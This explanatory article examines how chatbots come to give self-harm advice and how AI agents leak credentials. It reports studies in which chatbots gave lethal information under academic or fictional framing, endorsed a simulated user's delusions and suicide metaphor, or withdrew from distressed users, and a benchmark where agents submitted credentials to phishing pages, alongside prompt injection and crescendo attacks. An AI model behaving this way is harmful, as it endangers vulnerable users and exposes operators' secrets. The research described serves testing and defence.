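# Self-harm advice from chatbots and credential leaks from AI agents: how they happen, how they are found, and what they show about testing

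## Deployed chatbots and agents, and the two failures

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. Companies offer these models to the public in two main forms. A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, answers messages. In an agent, the model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and other software carries them out. Chatbots have given people in distress advice that could help them harm themselves, and agents have disclosed passwords and keys they held for their work.

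The BBC's *I wanted ChatGPT to help me*, an investigation from late 2025, describes Viktoria, a 20-year-old Ukrainian in Poland who talked to ChatGPT for up to six hours a day. When she began to discuss suicide that July, the chatbot assessed the plan she described. By the BBC's account it gave her no emergency contacts and never recommended professional help, although at some points it stated that it must not describe methods. Viktoria did not act on the advice, showed the messages to her mother and went into treatment. OpenAI's support team called the messages a "violation" of its safety standards, and the company said that they came from an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the chatbot's responses to distress. (In a separate case the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, allege in court that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life; OpenAI said that it had already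 trained ChatGPT to direct people to professional help.)

The agent example comes from a laboratory test. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a store of invented account details and asked them only to sort an email inbox. One email, mixed in with unrelated messages, led to a deceptive login page. The trick worked without telling the agents to ignore earlier instructions. All seven models tested submitted account details to such pages in at least some runs.

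In both cases, something reached a person or place it should not have. Some of what ChatGPT wrote to Viktoria would have been wrong for any reader, but some people, such as those who work on prevention, have good reason to read information about suicide. Similarly, typing a password into a bank's real login page may be exactly the task an agent was given. Whether an output is appropriate therefore depends largely on who or what receives it, which the model can infer only from text.

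### One message through a chatbot

People use a deployed system, which is a model together with everything around it in the product, including instructions, memory, tools, filters and settings. When someone types a message late in a long conversation, the company's software sends the model a system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before any conversation. Claude's includes guidance on handling sensitive conversations with care, according to Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users*. The software sends the earlier conversation again for each new reply. All of this has to fit into the context window, which is all the text a model can read when it produces its next reply.

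The model then writes its answer, and a second program may check it. This is usually a classifier, a model that sorts messages into categories, such as whether they show suicide risk. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes classifiers that block replies contrary to the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and people who have not logged in. On Claude.ai, a classifier checks for signs of suicidal thinking or fiction about suicide, and triggers a banner with helplines if it detects either. A classifier can also act before the model answers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes adding instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation, with spam and malware as the example.

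Companies assemble these parts differently. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for a workshop of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, compares the policies that developers had published by February 2026. Google's Gemini redirects a flagged prompt to crisis resources and does not continue the conversation. OpenAI combines sympathetic replies with referral to professional care. Meta offers a safety classifier to developers who build on its Llama models, and those developers decide whether to switch it on. Two products can therefore run the same Llama model while only one checks the replies, a difference that a test of the model alone would miss.

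### One task through an agent

An agent runs the same machinery in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's own computer. The harness, the software that passes text to the model and turns its replies into actions, first assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the files and network access the agent may use, the current folder and finally the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to print a file. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request can set off hundreds of these rounds. Each round includes the text of the earlier ones, until the harness replaces the history with a shorter version to save space.

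Whatever a tool returns, including any credentials, becomes part of what the model reads from then on. A credential is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password, an access token, a private key, or an API key (a string that a program sends to show that it may use a service). *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists nine types, including the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. The paper covers agent skills, which are packages of written instructions and code that add an ability to an agent. Many skills run directly on the user's machine with all the privileges of the program that hosts them, so they can read a file that holds a cloud password even if they don't need the password.

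A credential can enter and leave the loop at these points:

| Point in the loop | How a credential enters | Where it can go from there |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the model | The harness attaches its own key in a header | The server whose address the settings name |
| Opening prompt | The user types a password, or an operator supplies a store of accounts | The context window, and with it the model's provider in every later round |
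| Files, environment variables and skill code | The agent or a skill reads them | Printed output, which the harness copies into the context window; log files |
| Tool call | The model copies the credential out of the context window | Web forms, emails, network requests, new files |
| Final reply | The model repeats the credential | The user's screen and any stored transcript |

The key in the header is the best protected of these, because the server builds the model's prompt from the body of the request, not the header. Skill code can also leak a key when it is shared, since everyone who downloads a skill gets any key its author wrote into the code. A harness can write credentials to disk itself, as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did when it saved secrets in its settings files.

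Many of these movements are a normal part of the agent's job. Credential leakage is the exposure of a credential to a recipient or channel that the task neither declared nor required. Chen and colleagues use nearly the same definition, which covers accidents as well as theft. Ahmed and colleagues needed a rule that a program could check, so for each service $b$ they fixed a set $\mathcal{A}(b)$ of authorized destinations, which contains only the official address over a valid encrypted connection. A leak occurs when any of the account details for $b$ go to a destination $d \notin \mathcal{A}(b)$. A key printed into a log file can count as leakage under the broad definition but not under the narrow one, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

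The loop also makes prompt injection possible. In direct prompt injection, a user types text meant to override the system's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page or email, and the agent follows them. Codex gives each item in its prompt a role, and the roles rank in priority: system, developer, user, assistant. But a role is only a label that the model has learned to give more or less weight, so a sentence in an email can still work as an order. The deceptive login page in the inbox test didn't need an order, because it used phishing, which has worked on people for decades, to present disclosure as an ordinary step in the work.

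### What safety training does

A model's first training, on very large amounts of text, teaches it to continue text but does not specifically teach it to refuse requests. Safety training makes it more likely to refuse harmful ones. Anthropic describes the main technique, reinforcement learning, as rewarding the model for appropriate answers. The model produces replies, a scoring process rates them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the better-rated kinds of reply more likely. Anthropic decides what counts as appropriate using feedback from people and data it generates from its own idea of Claude's character. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to shift into supportive language.

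This procedure gives the model a tendency, not a rule that a later step could look up and enforce. The tendency is most reliable on inputs that resemble the training examples. The model also samples each fragment of its reply from a range of probable ones, so the same text can get different answers.

Anthropic's models did worse in longer test conversations than on single messages. On single messages that involved clear risk, its late-2025 models Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6%, 98.7% and 99.3% of the time. In longer conversations, Opus 4.5 scored 86% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 78%. The older Opus 4.1 scored 97.2% on single messages and 56% in longer conversations. The longer tests also marked models down for refusing too much or pressing helplines too hard, so a failed conversation need not contain dangerous advice. Anthropic ran all of these tests without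 the system prompt, so they measure the model and not the deployed system. But OpenAI reports the same pattern in its product. It says parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, so ChatGPT might point to a hotline at first and, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

The BBC reported OpenAI's estimate that 1.2 million people a week appear to express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT. Small failure rates matter at this scale, because if the chatbot failed one in a thousand of these people, it would fail 1,200 a week.

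### Filters and access limits

Filters and access limits sit outside the model, so they can still work when the model's training fails. Unlike an access limit, a filter is usually a classifier, so like the model it has learned from examples and makes mistakes. It scores each message, and someone has to choose the score at which it acts. OpenAI has seen content get past its filters, usually because the classifier underestimated the severity. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these cases but also block more harmless conversations.

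An access limit works without judging text. If the agent's account lacks permission to open a file, the operating system denies the request, however persuasive the email that prompted it. If a key never enters the agent's environment, the agent cannot send it anywhere. However, an access limit may not cover every tool the agent uses. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts what commands can access, applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

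Access limits also help far more against credential leaks than against self-harm advice. An operator can withhold a password from an agent, or issue it a token that opens one service and expires in an hour. No one can as easily remove what a general-purpose chatbot learned about self-harm in training, and the person at risk is the user it is meant to answer. Companies can restrict who gets an account (Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be 18 or over), but once a conversation has begun, protection depends on training and filters, both of which are probabilistic.

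### Red-teaming and monitoring

Since neither layer gives a guarantee, developers have to look for failures. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. Monitoring means examining real use, live or from records, for signs that the system has failed or is about to. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* mentions red-teaming before and after launch, as well as techniques for detecting misuse and penalties up to blocking accounts.

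Software now does much of this work. A simulated user is a language model that plays a person with a set profile in a test conversation, and an LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's replies against a written standard. A secret scanner searches files for text that looks like a credential. Results usually come as rates. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. The leak rate is the share of test runs with a deceptive recipient in which the agent discloses protected information. An agent that does nothing would have a leak rate of zero, so testers also need the false-refusal rate, which is the share of legitimate tasks that the system fails to carry out. Ahmed and colleagues count leaks and false refusals from recorded actions and ignore the agent's reports about itself.

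### The dispute over the word "security"

People disagree about whether harmful advice from a chatbot is a security matter, though they agree that a stolen password is. The answer can decide which team receives a report of harmful advice and whether anyone pays for the report.

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define safety as the avoidance of unintended harm and hold that security requires an intentional adversary. They illustrate the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. If random noise corrupts the message, a checksum, a short number computed from the text, will reveal the damage. But if Eve alters the message on purpose, she can compute a new checksum, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Calling both problems by one name invites people to pick the wrong tool. On this view, ChatGPT's replies to Viktoria were a safety failure, and the deceptive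 login page was an attack on security.

This works well for those two cases but less well for similar ones. When a careless skill prints a key into a log, no adversary has acted yet, but most security engineers would still treat the problem as theirs. Chatbots also present an awkward case. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an autobiographical essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who, while suicidal, deliberately bypassed the chatbot safeguards meant to protect him.

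Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) take the opposing view in *FLARE-AI*, defining a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, with or without malice. The ways they list to find such flaws include red-teaming, safety and security testing, and the investigation of failures in deployed systems, and they propose a single reporting form for all of them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) lends this view some support. It separates the hazard, such as self-harm, from the attack, such as role-play, and tries each request both plainly and in disguise. It defines a jailbreak as a manipulation of the prompt that aims to evade a safety policy. It applies the same written standard to the replies in both versions, so an attack changes how often the system fails but not what counts as a failure.

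Lin and colleagues have the better of it when the question is how to build a defence, because an attacker studies the defence and adapts, while a person in distress mostly does not. For finding failures, the broader definition seems more useful. Company practice follows neither consistently. In their bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, companies have mostly kept harmful content out. Google (2023) excluded answers to harmful questions when the answer was already available online. Its later AI programme leaves out jailbreaks, and Google's stated reason, in SecurityWeek's report, is that such a programme is the wrong format for "content-related issues". (SecurityWeek lists prompt injection among the exclusions too, whereas Longpre and colleagues count three of Google's four categories of prompt attack as in scope.)

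OpenAI (2026) opened a separate bounty for safety. The first item it lists is an attack, third-party prompt injection that makes a victim's agent leak sensitive information, and OpenAI may pass reports between its safety and security teams. Jailbreaks are out of scope. Other flaws that lead directly to user harm may qualify case by case if they have a discrete fix, but a tendency learned throughout a model's training rarely has one. For injection reports, the behaviour must also be reproducible at least 50% of the time, so an agent that leaked a password in one run out of ten would not qualify.

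## How chatbots come to give self-harm advice

Chatbots refuse most direct requests for self-harm advice and point the user to a helpline. They give the advice more often when the user presents the request as research or fiction, when the conversation is long, when the model has been agreeing with the user, and when the user only hints at the danger. A real conversation can combine several of these conditions. The evidence is stronger for some than for others. Some researchers changed one feature of a conversation and compared the replies. Others read transcripts of failures and inferred the cause, which is weaker evidence because a transcript alone can't show what the model would have written if the conversation had gone differently.

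### Requests presented as research or fiction

In some cases, the user asks for dangerous information and gives an acceptable reason, such as an essay or a novel. The reason is often true, so a chatbot that refused all such requests would fail students, novelists and people who work on prevention. The safeguard fails when the model treats the request as an academic or writing task even though the user said a few messages earlier that they wanted to hurt themselves. The earlier message is still in the context window, but it has too little effect on the reply.

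Schoene and Canca (2025), in *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, tested six systems: the paid and free versions of ChatGPT with GPT-4o, the search chatbot Perplexity AI, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Pi AI. They used two scripts, one of nine messages about self-harm and one of eleven about suicide. Each script began with a request that made the user's intent plain. Later messages recast the question as academic or hypothetical, but the user never took back the original statement.

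On the self-harm script, Pi and the free version of ChatGPT kept refusing to give harmful information, but the other four systems provided it. On the suicide script, only Perplexity and the paid version of ChatGPT provided it. Some systems stopped refusing within two turns of the first message. The paid ChatGPT began to supply information at the third message of the suicide script, refused at the eighth, and resumed after the user repeated that the purpose was academic.

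These counts group together very different failures. Claude gave general academic information about self-harm and named no methods or tools. Gemini went further but refused to compile a detailed list. The paid ChatGPT and Perplexity produced detailed, personalised information about suicide. Schoene and Canca checked this information with a doctor, who confirmed that it could be lethal. They set no numerical threshold for failure, and they adjusted the wording for some systems. The two versions of ChatGPT are also hard to compare, because the free account switched to another model once it reached its usage limit.

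Schoene and Canca consider two explanations: the model loses track of the user's stated intent, or it gives more weight to the academic framing. They think the first is unlikely, because the replies drew on other details from earlier in the conversation, but they could not look inside commercial systems to check. Their scripts also combined a new framing with repeated asking, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

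*Beyond Simulations* (2026) isolates the effect of framing better. It added one line claiming a work purpose to a set of risky prompts, and harmful replies generally became more common. With the line added, GPT-5.1 gave harmful replies to 54% of the prompts on self-harm and suicide, GPT-5.2 to 23% and GPT-5 to 13%. On eating disorders, the figures were 83%, 52% and 34%, in the same order. The paper also compares these models with Ash, a commercial product that scored 10% on self-harm and suicide, but the ranking of products warrants more caution than the effect of the added line. The explanation for how framing has this effect inside the model is still a hypothesis.

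In 2026 Schoene and Canca ran a larger test of eight chatbots on 16 mental health conditions, in hundreds of conversations. According to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*, most of the models now resisted repeated attempts to get around their safeguards on suicide and self-harm. They did much worse on other conditions, including eating disorders, substance use and bipolar disorder. The latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek each failed 81% of the time on sensitive mental health questions. Claude was the safest overall, and xAI's Grok matched Claude's Sonnet model.

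Hiding the user's intent still made failure more likely for every chatbot. When a researcher posed as a novelist, DeepSeek explained how a character could conceal postpartum depression from her doctor. The uneven progress suggests that companies trained their models on two specific topics, and that the models did not learn a more general habit of keeping a user's distress in view. (This is an inference from the results, since the companies haven't published enough about their training to confirm it.)

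### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. The last message in a long conversation may be no more alarming than the first, but it has much more text before it.

That October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes the company's graph of results from conversations of up to 40 turns about instructions for suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversations grew longer, and the October version was steadier. OpenAI was testing its own models, but the August version's decline at least supports the company's admission.

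Chatbots probably come to give self-harm advice through in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up patterns from the text in its context window. This ability lets a chatbot adapt to a user's vocabulary and tone. But the context window also includes the model's own replies, so a reply that is slightly too permissive becomes an example for the next one. Attackers deliberately exploit this in crescendo attacks, starting with harmless requests and escalating gradually by building on what the model has already written. A person in distress can produce a similar sequence without intending to.

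*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a study of delusions from the City University of New York and King's College London, directly tested the effect of a conversation's history. "AI psychosis" is the popular name for cases in which delusions, or fixed false beliefs, appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and begun keeping with him a log of evidence for the simulation.

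The team then gave this transcript to five models as though each had written the chatbot's side of it. Each test included none of the conversation, the first 50 turns or all 116, followed by a new message from Lee. The team used twelve of these messages at all three lengths and four more only after the full conversation. People who did not know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 on risky behaviours, such as accepting a delusion as true, and on safe ones, such as referring Lee to outside help.

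| Model | Mean risk | Mean safety | Effect of more history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Risk was already 1.65 with no history and did not change significantly |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o (2024 version) | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12, and safety fell from 0.71 to 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 at 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 |
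| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 at 50 turns, then levelled off |

The same conversation history made GPT-4o and Gemini more dangerous and made Claude and GPT-5.2 safer. Claude and GPT-5.2 used Lee's earlier messages as evidence that he was unwell. GPT-5.2 reminded him of something he had said about relying on the chatbot and called it a red flag. It also apologised for earlier replies that had gone along with his ideas, although it had not written them. Chatbots therefore commonly, but not inevitably, become less safe over a long conversation. A test on single messages can make GPT-4o look safer than it is late in a conversation, and GPT-5.2 look less safe.

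The team varied the history and kept the test messages the same, so this is much better evidence of cause than a collection of transcripts. But Lee's delusions grew as the conversation did, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) could help to separate them, because its simulated people have delusional beliefs in some conversations and not in others. Nicholls and colleagues also collected only one reply for most combinations. They used no system prompt, so they tested models rather than the products that people use.

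*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study for covering only five models, for using a script that adapted to the chatbot's replies, and for leaving out delusions about AI itself. The first criticism is fair. The adaptive script matters less, because all five models received the same finished transcript. The criticism about delusions seems overstated, because Lee had come to depend on a chatbot that claimed to be conscious.

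### Agreement and companionship

A user may describe a belief or a plan and look for confirmation without asking for any information, and the model bases its reply on that belief. Training a model to withhold instructions may do little in these cases, because the reply can do harm without containing any.

One of the messages that Nicholls and colleagues sent after the full conversation metaphorically described suicide as a passage to another state. GPT-4o endorsed the idea. Grok actively encouraged it, as did four of the five additional Grok replies that the team generated, while the fifth hedged. Gemini objected, but it based its argument on the rules of the simulation that Lee believed in. If Lee decided that Gemini had misunderstood those rules, the argument for staying alive would fail.

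Researchers call the tendency to agree with users sycophancy. The term covers both flattering users and adopting their view of the world, and a model can do one without the other. Nicholls and colleagues scored flattery separately and found that it did not consistently rise and fall with risk. GPT-4o flattered Lee only mildly, with a mean of 1.00 out of 3, but scored 2.13 for accepting his delusions. A developer could therefore train a model to stop flattering users without stopping it from adopting their beliefs, which is more dangerous.

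Warmth doesn't explain the failures either. Claude was warmest after the full conversation, at 2.80 out of 3, and remained one of the two safest models. GPT-4o had the lowest average warmth of the five. The study's evidence on companion roles is more suggestive. When Lee declared his love with no earlier conversation, Grok replied that it had no emotions. When the team rewrote the message to call the chatbot Anima and mention discoveries it and Lee had made together, Grok professed love in return. This exploratory check changed several details at once, so it can't show that the companion role caused the different reply.

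Companionship might also affect the user. Luke Nicholls suggested in 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* that the more someone likes a model, the more they may trust what it tells them about reality. He added that companies have incentives to encourage such attachment. The effect on trust is plausible, but a study with one fictional user could not test it.

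Two other papers tested parts of the agreement explanation by changing the conversation. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the replies of simulated teenagers within the same scenario. When the teenager pushed back against the chatbot's answer, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, but this result does not cover self-harm. *AI Psychosis* (2026) adjusted a chatbot's replies according to a running score of delusional language in the user's messages. The escalation weakened substantially, which suggests that the chatbot's replies contribute to it.

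The evidence for a link to harm in real people is weaker. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* describes a review of 17 reported cases by researchers at King's College London and their colleagues, who pointed to agreeable replies that build on a user's beliefs. They started with people who had already become ill and did not compare them with similar people who had not used a chatbot. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) makes much the same argument about sycophancy but states that nobody has yet established a causal relationship between chatbot use and psychosis.

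### Indirect signs of risk

Many people at risk of self-harm never say so. They mention a loss or ask a practical question that would worry a friend, and the model answers the question as written. Morrin describes a test in which GPT-5 was instructed to act as a therapist. The user mentioned losing a job, then made a factual request that hinted at a suicide plan, and GPT-5 supplied the information. Under the test's standard, it should have noticed the possible intent, withheld the information and responded to the distress.

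A model must first treat a message as dangerous before it will refuse, which is harder when nothing in the message mentions harm. In 2025, OpenAI gave the example of someone who has not slept for two nights and says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. It wrote that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger, or might take the message as play and explore the idea with curiosity. A model that misses the danger can go on to agree with the user, as GPT-4o did with Lee.

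Mpathic, a company that advises AI developers on high-risk conversations, tested six models on 300 suicide-related role plays of 10 to 15 turns, designed by 50 licensed clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that the models handled explicit suicide risk better than subtle signs. They did worse on eating disorders, where users may present dangerous behaviour as discipline or fitness. Mpathic's co-founder Danielle Schlosser attributes some of the trouble to training that makes models helpful and therefore inclined to agree. The test did not measure this, so it remains her informed opinion, and the leading developers pay Mpathic for advice. A report by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, quoted in Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*, found that chatbots responded well to clear prompts in brief exchanges but much worse in longer test conversations that imitated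 teenagers' use.

Earlier messages in a conversation can supply the missing evidence. GPT-5.2 sometimes treated Lee's delusions as metaphor or philosophy when given a single message, but responded more firmly when given 50 turns. If the warning sign came in another conversation, though, an ordinary chatbot may not have it in its context window.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this. A separate model writes short factual notes about serious safety concerns, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations for a limited time. OpenAI reports that safe replies in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% across separate conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant, and that the same set of updates brought a 50% improvement within single long conversations. It does not give the starting rates, so neither figure shows how often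 ChatGPT still fails. The gains suggest that missing context caused some of the failures, although OpenAI also changed the model's training when it added the notes.

### Withdrawal from the user

A chatbot can also fail a person by closing the conversation, which is a risk if a developer tries to fix these failures by making the model refuse sooner. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, measured this failure in OLMo-2-32b, a model that the Allen Institute for AI released with its training data and code.

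In one study, 43 mental health professionals and trainees played fictional clients in conversations with chatbots. Each client sent seven messages, each disclosing a new risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness or an earlier attempt. The participants worded the disclosures themselves and scored each reply before writing the next message. They scored 829 replies in total.

Nearly all the replies expressed sympathy and encouraged the client to seek help, and 41% named a specific resource. Only 14% invited the client to keep talking about the problem, and these invitations became rarer as the client made more disclosures. When the client disclosed past self-injury in the seventh message, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%, about a sixth of the chance when the same disclosure came first. Over the same conversations, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk, with the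 odds rising by 62% roughly every two turns, so the decline in invitations did not come from overlooking the danger. If the replies had been scored only on sympathy, recognition of risk and encouragement to get help, the later ones would have scored higher.

Each new message also added a disclosure, so the study can't show whether the disclosures or the length of the conversation caused the change. It covers one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven risk factors. The clinicians judged the replies against professional guidelines and did not measure how such replies affect people at risk.

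Still, a chatbot that withdraws from a conversation about suicide may do harm. Judd and colleagues cite clinical research in which asking about suicide did not plant the idea and may have reduced suicidal thinking. Many people confide in a chatbot because they fear judgement elsewhere, and they may feel rejected again if it withdraws. Morrin compares an abrupt refusal to a therapist walking out when the conversation becomes difficult, and cites psychotherapy research linking imposed endings to worse outcomes. He concedes that none of this proves that any particular chatbot rule is harmful.

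Schoene and Canca propose a stricter form of refusal, in which the protection becomes much harder to switch off once someone discloses an intention to harm themselves. That would have stopped the conversations in their 2025 test. However, they acknowledge that a person could leave out the intention and begin with the academic pretext. The rule would mainly protect people who are honest about their state, and it could teach them to hide it. It would also do little for someone like Lee, who mostly wanted agreement, or for someone who only hints at a plan.

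A chatbot can instead withhold the dangerous part of an answer and keep talking with the user. OpenAI trains its recent models to do this with a method it calls safe completions, which allows a partial or general answer rather than a flat refusal. When Lee asked for a letter telling his family that the simulation was real, GPT-5.2 declined and drafted a different one, saying that he had been questioning reality, that this had frightened him and that he could not deal with it alone. Nicholls and colleagues doubt that someone so deep in a delusion would necessarily accept the substitute. They also note that GPT-5.2's long, heavily formatted replies could feel distant, so even a safe answer might feel like withdrawal.

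## Testing chatbots with simulated users in distress

To test how a chatbot treats someone in distress, researchers need a user's messages and a standard for judging the replies. At first, people wrote the messages and graded the replies. Simulated users and LLM judges now do much of this work, so a small team can run hundreds of long conversations. But the team has to show that one model plays a distressed person convincingly and that another scores the replies as a clinician would.

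### Single questions

A model can recognize a good reply but fail to give one itself. RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) describes a study that used a standard assessment tool to test how well ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini evaluate responses to people with suicidal thoughts. Two of the three did this nearly as well as mental health professionals, and sometimes better. The researchers did not examine how the models themselves talked to people at risk.

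McBain and colleagues examined the chatbots' answers later in 2025, using 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had graded by risk. A good chatbot should answer a harmless question, such as one about national statistics, and become more cautious as the risk rises. The chatbots were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. When they declined to answer, they often gave generic advice to talk to a friend or a professional, or to call a hotline. ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated hotline number instead of 988, the current American one.

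Grading the questions by risk helps testers find both harmless questions that a chatbot refuses and dangerous ones that it answers. But a question in the middle of the scale might come from a student or from someone who described a plan to harm themselves ten messages earlier. A test that sends each question alone does not distinguish between them.

### People posing as teenagers

In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning charity, published *Fake Friend*, for which researchers posed as three 13-year-olds. One persona focused on self-harm and suicide, one on eating disorders and one on substance abuse. The report combines two exercises that press coverage often treated as one.

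In the first exercise, the researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for the three simulated teenagers, worked through a list of 20 prompts in conversations of up to two hours, and recorded the screen. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of these exchanges and reported, in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (published by PBS), that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity but then gave detailed, personalised plans. OpenAI said it was still refining ChatGPT.

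In the second exercise, the researchers sent the prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's API, the interface that other programs use to reach a model, and collected 1,200 responses. They judged 638 of these harmful, which gives the well-known figure of 53%. Altiorem's *Fake friend*, a summary of the report, adds that the rate was highest for eating disorders, at 66%, and that 47% of the harmful responses offered a personalised follow-up. Each persona had 20 prompts (Vilcarino, 2025), so the 1,200 responses amount to about 20 for each of 60 prompts.

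The two exercises show that ChatGPT's safeguards for teenagers could fail badly in 2025, but not how often a real 13-year-old would get a harmful answer. The 53% figure came from requests through the API, which can bypass the product's system prompt and any protection that depends on the account's age. The charity also chose the prompts and classified the replies itself. The live conversations are better evidence about the product because they went through ordinary accounts, but there were only a few.

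### An automated audit, step by step

Human testers are slow and expensive, and they tend to settle on tricks that produce failures quickly. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated alternative called SIM-VAIL. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026, but the detailed figures below come from the preprint.

The first step is to build 30 user profiles, each pairing one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six intents. The simulated user might want the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve a risky action, give reassurance, become a close companion, treat symptoms as trivial or treat them as admirable. The instructions for each profile describe the person's tone and reasoning, and forbid the simulated user from asking directly for step-by-step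 self-harm instructions. Any failure therefore happens without such a request.

Next, a language model plays a user with the given profile. Weilnhammer and colleagues mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for this role. The simulated user talked with nine chatbot models, two each from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok families, plus Llama 3.1. Each conversation lasted up to ten turns, counting one message and one reply as a turn, but ended early if the simulated user decided that it had drawn out a violation. The simulated user played each profile three times with each chatbot, which produced $30 \times 9 \times 3 = 810$ conversations with a median length of eight turns.

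An LLM judge then scores every turn, and the conversation as a whole, from 1 to 10 on a long list of behaviours. Three psychiatrists had chosen in advance the 13 behaviours most relevant to mental health, which include failing to respond properly to self-harm, reinforcing false beliefs, encouraging dependence and glamorising symptoms. The judge must quote the passages that support each score so that a person can check it.

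The team scored each turn to see when a conversation went wrong. On average, concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on. It rose fastest for users with mania or psychosis, and for users who wanted closeness or admiration for their condition. But individual conversations varied. In some the risk hardly changed, in others it climbed gradually or jumped after the first turn and stayed high, and in some it rose and then fell as the chatbot recovered.

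Weilnhammer and colleagues attribute the increase to a loop. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks whether an object is contaminated, and the chatbot reassures them. They feel better briefly, which teaches them to ask again, and the compulsion continues. Each reply could pass a single-message test, since reassuring a worried person is usually kind.

The simulated user was looking for failures and may have pushed harder as the conversation went on, and the preprint can't rule out that this explains the later risk. The published study has better evidence. According to the University of Oxford, when the researchers replaced a single concerning reply early in a conversation, the exchanges that followed became safer. So at least part of the later risk came from what the chatbot had already written, which fits the evidence on conversation history from Nicholls and colleagues.

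Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, but this was not true of Grok. Both Grok models did especially badly with manic users but about as well as the other models with users who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. GPT-4o did worse when users asked for approval of risky actions than when they sought reassurance.

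Weilnhammer and colleagues argue from these differences that no single score can represent a chatbot's safety, and that reducing one kind of harm may increase another. Anyone trying to fix a model does need more than one score. However, an overall score still captures a good deal, because a statistical summary of the 13 scores put 62.4% of the variation on one axis, running from good therapeutic quality to general concern, and only 8.5% on the next. The warning about trade-offs is based on how the scores varied together, not on an experiment that reduced one harm and measured the others.

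### Fifty thousand conversations

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, ran a much larger test. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 behaviours, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* reports that the test covered 77 model versions.

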